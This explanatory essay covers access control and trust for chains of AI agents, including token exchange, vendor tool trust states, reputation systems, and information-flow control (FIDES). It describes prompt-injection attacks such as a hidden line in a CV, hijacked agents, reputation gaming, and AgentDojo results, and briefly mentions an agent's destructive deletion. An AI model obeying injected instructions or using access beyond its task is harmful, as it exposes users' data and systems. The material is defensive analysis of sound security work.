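Suppose a recruiter asks the agent that sorts job applications to arrange an interview. That agent asks a scheduling agent in another department to find a free hour, which in turn calls a tool that reads staff calendars. The recruiter has logged in to the first agent, the first agent has proved its identity to the second, and the second has a key for the tool. Although every neighbouring pair has passed a check, the tool has no evidence that a recruiter asked for anything, and the recruiter may not know that the scheduling agent exists.

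According to the software company Red Hat's blog post *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), the user authenticates only to the agent, but the real transaction is with the agent and everything behind it. In many current systems, the agent passes the user's token along unchanged or uses a fixed key that carries no information about the user.

The first agent's trust score summarises how well it does its own work. The score is weak evidence of how well the agent chooses helpers, and no evidence that a helper's reply is free of hidden instructions. The policy engine therefore has to evaluate the whole chain of agents and tools.

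### Minimum or product along the chain

Suppose a chain of five links works only if every link acts properly, and each does so with probability 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.77, which is correct if the links fail independently. Taking the minimum gives 0.95, which is correct if the links always fail together, as when all five run on the same model and a hidden instruction fools either all of them or none. In the worst case, no two links fail at the same time, so the five 5% risks add up to 25% and the chain works with probability 0.75.

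The true figure is therefore between 0.75 and 0.95, and multiplying is a sensible default because it gives a result near the cautious end. It also shows that a long chain needs very reliable links, since each of the five needs about 0.998 for the chain to reach a threshold of 0.99. Multiplying is too pessimistic if a later link reliably catches earlier mistakes, for example because a person approves the final action.

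The minimum is the right rule for permissions, which aren't probabilities. Suppose the recruiter can read calendars, the sorting agent can read calendars and CVs, and the scheduling agent can read and change calendars. The request should carry permission only to read calendars, because that is the only permission all three share. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses this rule, limiting an agent's authority to the intersection of the permissions in its delegation chain. An engine can use the intersection to decide what a request may do, and the product to estimate how likely the chain is to do it properly.

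### The confused deputy

The intersection rule addresses an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts it, a compiler there had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

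An AI agent can make the same mistake. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the human resources database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent uses its own administrative access to answer. The deputy can also be a second agent, as in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent to act for it. Language models are especially susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

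Tymshare could have made its compiler check the user's permissions before opening the debugging file. A language model is harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. The permission check therefore has to be outside the model, at the enforcement point.

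Under the intersection rule, the employee can't get the salaries because their own permissions don't include them. But the rule doesn't stop the poisoned CV. If the recruiter and the agent both have permission to open the staff list, the agent can still open it, even though the recruiter asked only for an interview. The agent needs narrower permissions than its user has.

### A new token for each step

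Red Hat's design uses OAuth token exchange, a standard way to swap one access token for another. Before the sorting agent calls the scheduling agent, it presents the recruiter's token to an identity provider, the service that issues credentials. The provider returns a new token that:

- works only with the scheduling agent;
- allows fewer actions, such as reading three calendars;
- expires sooner, perhaps in five minutes;
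- names both the recruiter and the agent acting for the recruiter.

The scheduling agent repeats the exchange before it calls the calendar tool. An attacker who hijacks the scheduling agent can't use its token to access the staff list. If the first agent had forwarded the original token, the attacker could have used all the access that token carried.

Narrow tokens reduce the loss L in the cost formula but leave the probability p unchanged, because they don't make a hijacking less likely. With a benefit of 10, cutting the loss from 990 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.50, which the five-link chain meets with its probability of 0.77.

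Token exchange has gaps, though. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that a token can record who delegated to whom even when the infrastructure doesn't calculate a narrower permission at each step. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read documents and send email can send a confidential document to an outsider without exceeding either permission. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the system in *Bounded Agents* keeps a session history so it can refuse prohibited combinations.

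Cancelling access is also complicated, because stopping the sorting agent may leave the scheduling agent running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for permission changes to interrupt work in progress instead of waiting for the next task. But an organisation may not want to cut off an agent that other users still need. The survey describes VERA, a system that removes one delegation at a time and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent authorisation remains.

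The hardest part is deciding what the narrow token should allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the unsolved problem as how to tie a task described in ordinary language, and the chain of decisions that follows, to a permission that software can enforce. For example, "Arrange an interview" doesn't specify access to three calendars. If the agent chooses the scope itself, a hijacked agent can ask for too much. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require every step's authority to trace back cryptographically to a human grant, but this helps only if the grant was narrow.

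### Ericsson's trust states for shared tools

A tool can also become unreliable after an agent has started using it. In July 2026, three Ericsson engineers proposed a way to handle this in telecom networks, where one company's agents may use another company's tools. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* gives the example of a Vendor B tool that recommends antenna settings to Vendor A's agent. After a faulty update, Vendor B notices the problem and restricts the tool internally, but Vendor A's agent keeps following its recommendations because nobody has told Vendor A.

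The proposal gives every tool a score from 0 to 100 and one of six states. The thresholds and waiting periods below are the defaults, which operators can change.

| State | What the tool may do | How it usually gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | May read and write under extra monitoring | It is new |
| Trusted | Full use | At least 7 days of learning with fewer than 2 anomalies |
| Monitored | Full use with extra monitoring | Score below 70 |
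| Restricted | Read only | Score below 50 after at least 24 hours in Monitored |
| Revoked | Nothing | Score below 20 after at least 4 hours in Restricted |
| Deregistered | Nothing, permanently | An operator removes it |

The system subtracts weighted penalties from a starting score of 100. The antenna tool's recommendations drift from the approved settings, which takes off 0.3 × 60 = 18 points. Worse network performance takes off 0.25 × 40 = 10, and an anomaly takes off 0.2 × 15 = 3. The score falls to 69, so the tool becomes Monitored. To avoid double counting, the system applies only the larger of the first two penalties if the same action caused both within 60 seconds. The score would then be 79 and the tool would stay Trusted.

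A Restricted tool needs an operator's approval and a score of at least 70 to become Monitored, then 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 to become Trusted again. This makes recovery slower than a simple threshold would. But if an operator changes the policy with automatic recovery switched on, the published algorithm can move a tool with a high enough score from Restricted through Monitored to Trusted in one pass.

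The proposal also makes the system lower trust one state at a time, which is dangerous. A Trusted tool whose score falls to 0 becomes Monitored and can keep changing the network for 24 hours. At two calls a minute, that allows 2,880 calls. An operator can bypass the waiting periods by changing the policy. The system can revoke a new tool immediately for a critical violation, but it has no such rule for a Trusted tool, which may have more access. It would be safer to revoke any tool immediately for a critical violation.

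When a tool's state worsens, Vendor B's system notifies every subscribed management system. Vendor A's agent then stops using the tool's recommendations and returns to its own settings. Vendors act on the state instead of the score because they may use different thresholds. The system also searches the past 72 hours of logs for changes the tool made. In the example, it finds 847 changes affecting three network slices (virtual networks on shared equipment), so the operator can review those first.

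However, each vendor evaluates its own tools. The Ericsson engineers acknowledge that competing vendors have a reason to hide their own faults and exaggerate each other's, and the proposal has no real-time defence against this.

### How a penalty spreads

Other tools may depend on the faulty one, so the proposal also lowers their scores:

penalty for a dependent tool = P₀ × γ^h

P₀ is the original penalty, h is the number of steps between the two tools, and γ is a damping factor between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5. The penalty stops after three steps.

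In the worked example, the original penalty is the 18 points for drifting recommendations. A tool that allocates network capacity uses those recommendations directly, so it loses 18 × 0.5 = 9 points. Its score drops from 95 to 86, and it stays Trusted. A tool that depends on the capacity tool loses 4.5 points, the next loses 2.25, and any tool further away loses nothing. If the tool that loses 4.5 points had started at 74, it would fall to 69.5 and become Monitored.

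Damping keeps one fault from shutting down the whole network, but the formula accounts only for a tool's distance from the fault, not how much the tool depends on the faulty output. A tool that copies faulty recommendations unchanged is as wrong as their source but loses only half as many points, the same as a tool that checks them carefully. An organisation could set a separate damping factor for each connection, based on how much the dependent tool's output changes when its input is wrong.

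### What the Ericsson simulation found

The engineers simulated a network with three vendors, 15 agents and 30 tools. Faults occurred at random, about once every two hours, and each lowered a tool's score by 10 to 30 points. Each run covered 72 hours, and the main comparison used 1,000 runs.

| Arrangement | Assumed time to detect a fault | Services affected |
|---|---|---|
| No trust system | 3 hours on average | 7.71 |
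| Each vendor monitors its own tools | 33 minutes on average | 3.82 |
| Vendors also build private links in pairs | 0.2 to 0.8 seconds across vendors | 3.24 |
| Proposed standard | 0.055 seconds on average | 3.01 |

The standard reduces the number of affected services by 61% compared with no trust system, but by only 7% compared with private links. Its main advantage over those links is less integration work. Five vendors would need ten private links, or five implementations of one standard.

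These results come from a simulation of a proposed standard. The engineers built a prototype and checked its functions, but they modelled the detection times instead of measuring them in a working network. The main measure is also unclear. They describe it as the number of service-affecting calls during the detection period, calculated as detection time times the call rate, but no fixed rate gives both 7.71 for three hours and 3.01 for 55 milliseconds.

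In 200 further runs, the spreading penalties caught 91.7% of the tools that had degraded, but 31.7% of the tools they restricted had not degraded. The test may make the method look better than it is, because the engineers created some of the faults by assigning a 30% chance of degrading to each tool that the cascade had reached. Their advice on damping is also inconsistent. One passage recommends a γ of 0.7 to 0.9 for safety-critical services, while another suggests a low value.

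### Reputation from other parties' ratings

An organisation that has never used a particular agent can ask for ratings from others that have. But those ratings are useful only if the raters are honest, so the organisation also has to decide how much to trust each rater.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses this problem in file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered fake files. Each user, or peer, counts its good downloads from each other peer and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative totals to zero, then divides each total by the sum of them all. The resulting ratings add up to 1, so a malicious peer can't give an accomplice a rating above 1.

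The system then weights each rating by the rater's own score:

score of j = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼ × score of 1 + c₂ⱼ × score of 2 + …) + a × pⱼ

Here c₁ⱼ is the share of peer 1's trust that goes to peer j. The system repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The last term protects against collusion by giving a fixed share, a, to a few peers that the designers already trust, such as the network's founders. For those peers pⱼ is positive, and for all other peers it is 0.

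Suppose Ann is pre-trusted and gives all her trust to Ben. Ben gives 90% of his to Ann and 10% to a colluder who once sent him a good file. That colluder and a second one give all their trust to each other. Without the fixed share, the colluders eventually get all the trust, because they receive some through Ben's rating and never pass any back. With the fixed share a set to 0.2, Ann ends with 0.47, Ben with 0.38 and the two colluders with 0.15 together. If Ben had given the colluders nothing, they would have 0, no matter how highly they rated each other.

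In a simulated network where 40% of peers were malicious and colluding, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. The defence depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well, since a single colluder among them would compromise it. EigenTrust scores are relative. In a network of 1,000 equally honest peers, each might score 0.001, so the scores can rank peers but can't be compared with a fixed threshold such as 0.99.

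Kamvar and colleagues also tested more careful attackers. When malicious peers sent good files half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. Other attackers used "spies", peers that sent only good files and used their reputation to recommend malicious peers. This group had to provide about 400 good files to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 for attackers without spies. Spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. Similarly, an agent might do excellent work and still recommend a dishonest helper. EigenTrust also doesn't deal with a peer that sends one virus in every 100 files, because the peer's ratings remain mostly good.

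### False identities

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many false identities instead of recruiting accomplices. EigenTrust sends 10% of downloads to peers with a score of 0, to give newcomers a chance. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of new identities, so honest newcomers are rarely chosen. Each time someone picks one of the false identities, the attacker sends a fake file from it and then replaces that identity with a new one.

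Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create, for instance by requiring a puzzle that computers can't solve. Such a puzzle won't work in a marketplace for AI agents, where the honest participants are computers too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that agents could deposit assets and forfeit them for unsafe or malicious behaviour.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof that no symmetric reputation rule can fully resist false identities. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all participants alike, so an attacker can copy the pattern with invented participants. EigenTrust breaks the symmetry with pre-trusted peers, but someone has to choose them.

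Another way is to start from the buyer's own payments. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments by AI agents for online services, worth $6.1 million in total. Ranking services by how often agents use them is easy to cheat, because an attacker can pay itself repeatedly. They cite an estimate that faking a median reputation this way costs $0.0027.

The system gives a new service credit with a buyer only if another customer pays both the new service and one the buyer already pays. A false customer therefore has to spend real money with a service the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, cheating the best-predicting version cost 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary rule based on what similar customers buy. That version also put the service a buyer chose next in first place for 23.6% of buyers, compared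 with 3.7% for ranking by usage.

The protection is small in dollar terms. Buyers in the full dataset spent an average of about $37, and 20% of that is about $7, so a fraud that earns more than that would still be worthwhile. The defence also assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar that most of these payments use.

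### Experiments with language-model agents

Xia and Wang tested whether an agent's reputation for one skill should count towards another. They used results from 14 language-model agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The best agent for phone tasks was different from the best for payments, which is a reason to keep a score for each skill. But an agent may have few results for a given skill, so their system borrows evidence from related ones:

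score = (direct successes + β × related successes) / (direct attempts + β × related attempts)

With a β of 0.1, a related result counts a tenth as much as a direct one. Suppose an attacker completes one easy music task and has never made a payment. If the system treats music and payments as related skills, the attacker's payment score is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.0, which beats an honest agent with 95 successes in 100 payments. Lowering β doesn't help, because it cancels out of the fraction.

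In the experiment, one fabricated result was enough for this attack to raise "routing regret" from 0 to 0.94. Regret is the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one the system chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Xia and Wang limited the attack by refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct results, but an attacker can get past this by supplying some direct results.

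The beta rule's allowance for missing evidence would also help, but only by making the attacker complete more easy tasks to earn a high score. Adding 1 to the successes and 2 to the attempts gives the attacker 1.1 / 2.1 = 0.52 after one easy music task. After 1,000 of them, it would score 101 / 102 = 0.99.

Other experiments looked at trust in what agents tell each other. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied the level of trust between agents in 1,488 interaction chains and found that more trust brought more risk. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested a system that scores both messages and the agents that send them. The system remained effective when one, two or three of four agents were compromised. In a test with agents running on GPT-4o, it detected more than 79% of malicious messages for every type of attack. If the system's errors are independent, an attacker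 who sends ten malicious messages at a 79% detection rate has about a 91% chance of getting at least one through.

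## Do scores make better decisions than fixed rules?

A fair comparison would give a score and a set of fixed rules the same requests and evidence, then count each one's mistakes. Researchers rarely do this. *Agentic-ZTA*, whose design combines vetoes with a confidence-weighted mean, reports one of the few direct comparisons, in which the fixed rules performed better.

### Agentic-ZTA and a list of if-then rules

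The researchers generated 160 synthetic access requests for a simulated military network. Half met every requirement, with a valid certificate, Secret clearance, a multifactor login, a single session, verified firmware and current updates. The other half had faults such as a failed login factor, several sessions at once or outdated software, and the correct decision was to refuse them. The system, which used the language model Llama 3.1, decided 152 requests (95.0%) correctly. It wrongly granted three and wrongly refused five.

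The text describes 80 requests of each kind, but the results table contains 78 that the system should have refused and 82 that it should have allowed. The published precision of 93.9% (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall of 96.3% (the share of bad requests refused) match the text, so two cells in the table are probably swapped. The swap doesn't affect the accuracy, which is 95.0%. Because the sample is small, if 3 of 80 bad requests got through, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, at 95% confidence.

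The paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.950. This measure normally summarises how well a score works across all possible thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. But a single threshold is enough to produce the same number. The table implies that the system refused 96.2% of bad requests and 6.1% of good ones, which gives:

(0.962 + 1 − 0.061) / 2 = 0.950

The figure therefore adds nothing to the error counts, and it doesn't help anyone choose between a threshold of 0.70 and one of 0.85.

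It is also unclear how much the score affected the results, because the paper doesn't report how many refusals came from a veto and how many from a score below the threshold. It mentions only one refusal based on the score, for a read request with too many privileges. The identity evaluator could veto requests for many of the faults in the test, such as a failed login factor or a duplicate session, so the score may have decided only a few cases.

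The researchers then wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then conditions, which made no mistakes on the same 160 requests. On one example request, the conditions took less than a millisecond, while the language models took 46 seconds when only the core evaluators ran. A request that needed both groups took 134 seconds. The test machine had no graphics processor, so better hardware would probably narrow the gap.

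The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because the correct answers seem to follow from the same policies as the rules, so a program without bugs would be almost guaranteed to score 100%. The test also describes no borderline requests, where a good score might have an advantage. But it does show that the language models made errors on a problem that a short list of conditions had already solved.

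The researchers argue that AI agents can still do better at recognising new threats, adapting to new policies and working without rules written by an administrator. The 160 requests don't test whether agents are better at recognising new threats. The claim that they work without written rules is doubtful, because the policies they look up in one example are seven written rules, each with conditions, a priority and an effect of ALLOW or DENY. Changing a policy in the knowledge base did change the agents' decision without retraining, but editing an if-then rule would do the same.

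This test mainly compared language models with rules. Ordinary software would calculate a score from the same fields about as fast as the rules run, and it would always produce the same score for the same input.

### Jeong and Yang's weighted sum

Jeong and Yang (2025), in *A Trust Score-Based Access Control Model for Zero Trust Architecture*, propose a score of that kind. It has four parts, each worth up to 100 points:

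score = 0.4 × behaviour + 0.3 × network + 0.2 × device + 0.1 × threat history

Each part is the sum of five items worth up to 20 points. Behaviour, for example, includes failed logins, unusual hours and large downloads. The system grants access at a score of 80 or more, asks for another login factor at 60 to 79, and refuses access below 60. In one example, an employee connects from a public network on a personal device and scores 80 for behaviour, 50 for network, 65 for device and 80 for threat history. The total is 68, so the system asks for another factor.

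Jeong and Yang tested how much each part affects the score. Lowering one part from 90 to 30 reduced the total by 24 points for behaviour, 18 for network, 12 for device and 6 for threat history. Each reduction is just the part's weight multiplied by the 60-point change, so the test adds no information about which evidence matters.

In a second test, they kept the four parts at 85, 75, 65 and 55 and changed the weights. Raising the weight of behaviour from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the total from 69 to 81, and doing the same for threat history reduced it from 71 to 59. They conclude that the total is most sensitive to behaviour and threat history. But changing those two weights was bound to have the largest effect, because those parts had the highest and lowest values. If network had been set at 85 and behaviour at 75, the total would have been most sensitive to network and threat history.

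A more useful test of a weighted sum is to give one input a very bad value and every other input a perfect one. These results follow from the published weights and point tables.

| What is wrong | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address in the worst category, marked for immediate blocking | 94 | Allow |
| That address, a known malicious VPN and malicious traffic | 82 | Allow |
| Worst possible threat history | 90 | Allow |
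| Worst possible network score | 70 | Ask for another factor |
| Worst possible behaviour score | 60 | Ask for another factor |

No single part of the score can cause a refusal, even if that part is zero. According to the point table, the worst addresses should be blocked immediately, but the formula subtracts only 6 points for them. A rule that blocks those addresses regardless of score would fix this particular problem.

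Jeong and Yang report 95.9% accuracy on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic records labelled as normal or as attacks. This result is hard to trust because they calculated the threat-history part of the score from fields that include those labels, so the score contains part of the answer it is supposed to predict. Their 99.99% accuracy on a second collection, CICIDS2017, may have the same problem, since they prepared that data in a similar way. They attribute the high figure to the distinctive traffic of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests.

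Neither dataset closely matches the design. The device part of the formula is supposed to use security updates, antivirus software and encryption, but the UNSW-NB15 test uses packet counts and similar traffic data instead. Most of the 20 items in the score therefore remain untested.

Even if we accept the accuracy figure, we can learn little from it about ordinary use. The published error rates imply that about 68% of the UNSW-NB15 records were attacks, and that the model wrongly flagged about 8% of the normal ones. In many real systems, at most one request in 10,000 is an attack. At one in 10,000, the same error rates would produce more than 800 false alarms for each attack caught.

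The paper also compares the score with three older methods, including fixed permissions for each job role, but only on speed, so the comparison provides no evidence that the score makes better decisions. The score took 0.014 milliseconds per record and the others took about 0.05. The difference hardly matters in practice, because collecting the evidence and sending messages took more than 100 milliseconds in the Ulm timing test.

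### Risk-based login at Telenor

The best evidence for scores comes from human logins. Wiefling and colleagues replayed more than a year of logins at Telenor and calculated how often a system using a risk score would have asked legitimate users for extra proof. They tested the score against several kinds of attacker, all of whom already had the victim's password. A naive attacker connects from anywhere in the world. A VPN attacker uses an IP address in the victim's country and a popular browser, and a targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser.

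For users with 12 earlier logins, the median number of logins for each extra check was:

| Attackers blocked | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No checks | 12 | 12 |

These results compare well with asking for a second factor at every login, but less well for people who log in rarely. At a setting that blocked 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, daily users faced a check at about every fourth login, but people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. Telenor's users logged in only 3.8 times on average during the study, so many never built up a history of 12 logins.

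The 87 real account takeovers were harder to detect. Catching 68 of them required a check about every six logins, and catching four more required one every 1.7 logins. At one check every six logins, Telenor's 12.5 million successful logins would have led to about 2 million checks, or roughly 30,000 for each known takeover stopped. That might be acceptable when a check means typing a code from an email, but it would be terrible if each check meant refusing an urgent payment.

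Wiefling and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which only checks for exact matches between the current login and the user's earlier ones. It is close to a fixed rule, such as "ask for more proof if the address or browser is new". At its strictest useful setting, it blocked about 98% of naive attackers and 95% of VPN attackers, short of the statistical score's 99.5%. It was also hard to adjust, because moving the threshold by one step cut the share of targeted attackers it blocked from 96% to 53%, with no setting in between.

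The statistical score did better because it also considers how common each value is across the whole site. In the earlier study of the smaller service, Wiefling and colleagues found that most users with 12 logins never faced a check at settings that blocked less than 98% of targeted attackers.

Both studies replayed old logins, so they don't show how attackers would adapt or how many users would give up when asked for more proof. The simulated attackers in the Telenor study came from addresses already known for attacks. Still, the comparison used real data from millions of people, and the score clearly beat the simple rule.

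### What a fixed rule can guarantee

Scores are well suited to login because a mistake in either direction usually does limited harm. An honest user who is wrongly flagged can pass the extra check, and the service can end a stolen session. Fixed rules have several advantages where one mistake can do serious damage.

An auditor can check a rule such as "no request from a blocked address gets access" by reading it. A weighted sum also gives the same result for the same inputs, but its behaviour is harder to see. Jeong and Yang's 20 items, with five levels each, have about 95 trillion possible combinations. An auditor can still test the worst cases, as in the earlier table, but only if someone thinks to do it.

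Outsiders have even less information when a company keeps its scoring method private. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) tested the login systems of Google, Amazon and Facebook by trying different logins and watching the response. Several of their test cases rarely triggered an extra check, and Google's response varied with how they had created the account. Such tests can reveal these differences but not the reasons for them. With a published rule, outsiders could tell whether a difference was deliberate or a fault.

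A fixed rule can also act as a veto, so a perfect record can't make up for a revoked certificate.

The third advantage of fixed rules is that a rule that blocks the harmful action itself will block it however many times an attacker tries. If a filter catches 99% of prompt injections and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 300 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can also study which messages work and improve the next one.

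### How FIDES tracks untrusted data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies such a rule to AI agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make no attempt to recognise hidden instructions. They record where each piece of data came from and limit what the agent can do after reading it. The method works as follows:

1. The software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
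2. New data inherits the labels of whatever went into it. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.
3. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the agent's main model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass the text to another tool without reading it.
4. If the text needs summarising, a second language model without access to any tools can do it. The summary is also untrusted, so the main model again gets only its name.
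5. Before any action with consequences, a policy engine checks the labels. Depending on the action, it may require that the agent chose it before reading anything untrusted, or that everyone who receives the data has permission to read it.

The main model can open untrusted text if it needs to. Everything in its context then counts as untrusted, and the policy engine blocks many of its later actions.

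Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to summarise three CVs and send her the result. The main model can plan all the steps without reading the CVs. A hidden line in a CV could spoil the summary, because the second model reads the CVs, but the line couldn't make the agent open the staff list. The policy engine doesn't need to estimate whether a CV is suspicious.

The request "book an interview with anyone who says they are free on Friday" is harder, because the next step depends on what a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues suggest that the second model could return only a yes or a no, which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction. A strict policy would still treat that answer as untrusted, so the organisation would have to allow an exception.

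### Attacks stopped and tasks left undone

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hidden instructions planted in the data. Against an ordinary, unprotected GPT-4o agent, 152 of these injections succeeded. Twenty succeeded when a defence removed unnecessary tools at the start of each task, and none succeeded with the policy engine switched on.

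The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers excluded after checking them by hand. Across their tests, they excluded cases such as attacks that only changed some text and messages that the policy allowed. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it. An organisation doesn't have a list of future attacks, so its labels will be less complete.

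The rule also prevented a lot of useful work. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. The policy caused only part of this loss. In banking, FIDES completed 65.0% of tasks with the policy switched off, so most of the drop from 98.8% came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with text it couldn't see. Stronger models should reduce that part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same policy grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

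Whether FIDES is worth the tasks it leaves undone depends on how often attacks happen. In banking, it left about 46 more tasks undone per 100 than the unprotected agent. If each completed task is worth 10 and each undone one is worth nothing, that is an average loss of 4.63 per task. If a successful attack causes a loss of 990, FIDES makes up for the undone tasks when at least one task in about 214 would otherwise end in a successful attack. If the loss per attack is 100,000, one in about 21,600 is enough.

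FIDES protects only against the threat it was designed for. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the model and the tools are trustworthy, and they note that a model can make harmful mistakes even when all its data is trusted. The PocketOS deletion seems to have been such a mistake, since neither account of it mentions a hidden instruction. A policy that only checked whether the agent had read untrusted text might have allowed it.

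### Fewer approvals instead of more refusals

An agent whose action is blocked may still finish its task if it can ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests were unfair to fixed policies because they counted a task as failed if the policy blocked a step, then compared the result with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In practice, many companies make an agent ask for approval before every action with consequences, so a fairer test would measure how many of those approvals a policy makes unnecessary.

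Even a basic policy reduces the number of approvals needed, because nobody has to approve an action that clearly satisfies it. On AgentDojo, a basic policy cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, then built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that uses information about the policy to plan its actions. Before opening untrusted text, the agent must explain why it needs to and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can also ask the user to vouch for the text. For example, if an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

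At best, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES. When no approvals were available, it improved the completion rate by up to 9%. On a second benchmark, WASP, it needed no approvals, but none of those tasks required the agent to choose its next step based on untrusted text.

These tests included no attacks and assumed that the person approves every action a legitimate task requires. Vouching for a whole email is riskier than it looks from the number of approvals. A person who approves actions one at a time might notice "send the staff list to this address", but could easily miss one hidden line in a long email. Once they vouch for the email, the policy would no longer stop the agent from obeying that line.

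### Why NIST separated its assurance levels

NIST faced a similar choice between one number and several in its digital identity guidelines. These used to give each online service one of four levels of assurance, and that single level covered both how carefully someone had checked a user's real identity and how hard the user's login was to steal. The weakest part determined the overall level, so a service that needed strong logins also had to demand strong proof of identity.

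A single assurance level was a poor fit for many services. A support forum for patients may need a login that is very hard to steal, because the messages are sensitive, but have no reason to collect anyone's legal name. In 2017, NIST's SP 800-63-3 replaced the single level with separate ones for proof of identity, for login, and for federation, where one organisation relies on another's login. The organisation chooses each level according to its own risks. The 2025 revision, SP 800-63-4, keeps the three separate scales.

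The old system didn't let a strong login compensate for weak proof of identity, so NIST's change isn't direct evidence against weighted sums. But the change does show that a policy engine can't apply different requirements to the components of a score if it receives only a single number, such as "level 3" or "0.85".

### Where fixed rules do worse

Fixed rules have thresholds too, though they may be less visible. If a rule allows an employee to open fewer than 100 records a day, somebody chose that number, and an employee who opens 99 gets a completely different response from one who opens 100. A trusted/untrusted label is also a threshold. In the AgentDojo tests, if any attack used the body of an email, the researchers treated every email body as untrusted, whether it came from a stranger or from the user's manager. A score could rate the manager's emails as more trustworthy, but an attacker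 who had stolen the manager's account might then be trusted too.

Rules also become outdated. When a browser releases a new version, a rule that looks for an exact match flags millions of honest users as unfamiliar. Wiefling and colleagues observed that methods that ignored data from the site's other users handled such changes badly. Their preferred score adjusts as the new version becomes common among those users, without anyone editing a rule.

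Scores need maintenance too. When Wiefling and colleagues used machine learning to set thresholds from 24 successive slices of Telenor's data, the share of targeted attackers blocked varied from 87% to more than 99%. An outdated rule may be easier to notice than a drifting score, because the rule produces many similar complaints, while the score may only let in a few more attackers.

A rule with a gap can also fail every time an attacker uses that gap. Suppose an administrator labels a shared project folder as trusted, and an attacker gets permission to write to it. FIDES would treat the attacker's text as safe, however strange the agent's next actions were. A score that also counted unusual activity might still detect the attack. This is a good reason to also score actions that a fixed rule mainly decides.

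The most common drawback is that useful work doesn't get done. An ordinary agent with the strict policy completed only one in five messaging tasks. An organisation that loses that much work may switch the policy off, leaving it with neither a rule nor a score.

### Which method suits which action

The choice between a score and a fixed rule depends mainly on whether someone can reverse the action, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether there are enough past cases with known outcomes to check the score against. These criteria are a reasonable starting point, but they are untested.

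| Action | Reversible? | Possible loss | Evidence for a score | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person logs in to an ordinary account | Mostly | Moderate | Many logins, few known attacks | Score, with an extra check in the middle range |
| Agent adds a note to an applicant's file | Yes | Small | Many cases, quick corrections | Score, or allow and log |
| Agent issues a small refund | Partly | Small each, large in total | Good if the warehouse records returns | Fixed limit on amount and total, then a score |
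| Agent changes settings with another company's tool | Usually | Large if the fault spreads | Mixed, since each company monitors its own tool | Fixed limits on the settings, then a score |
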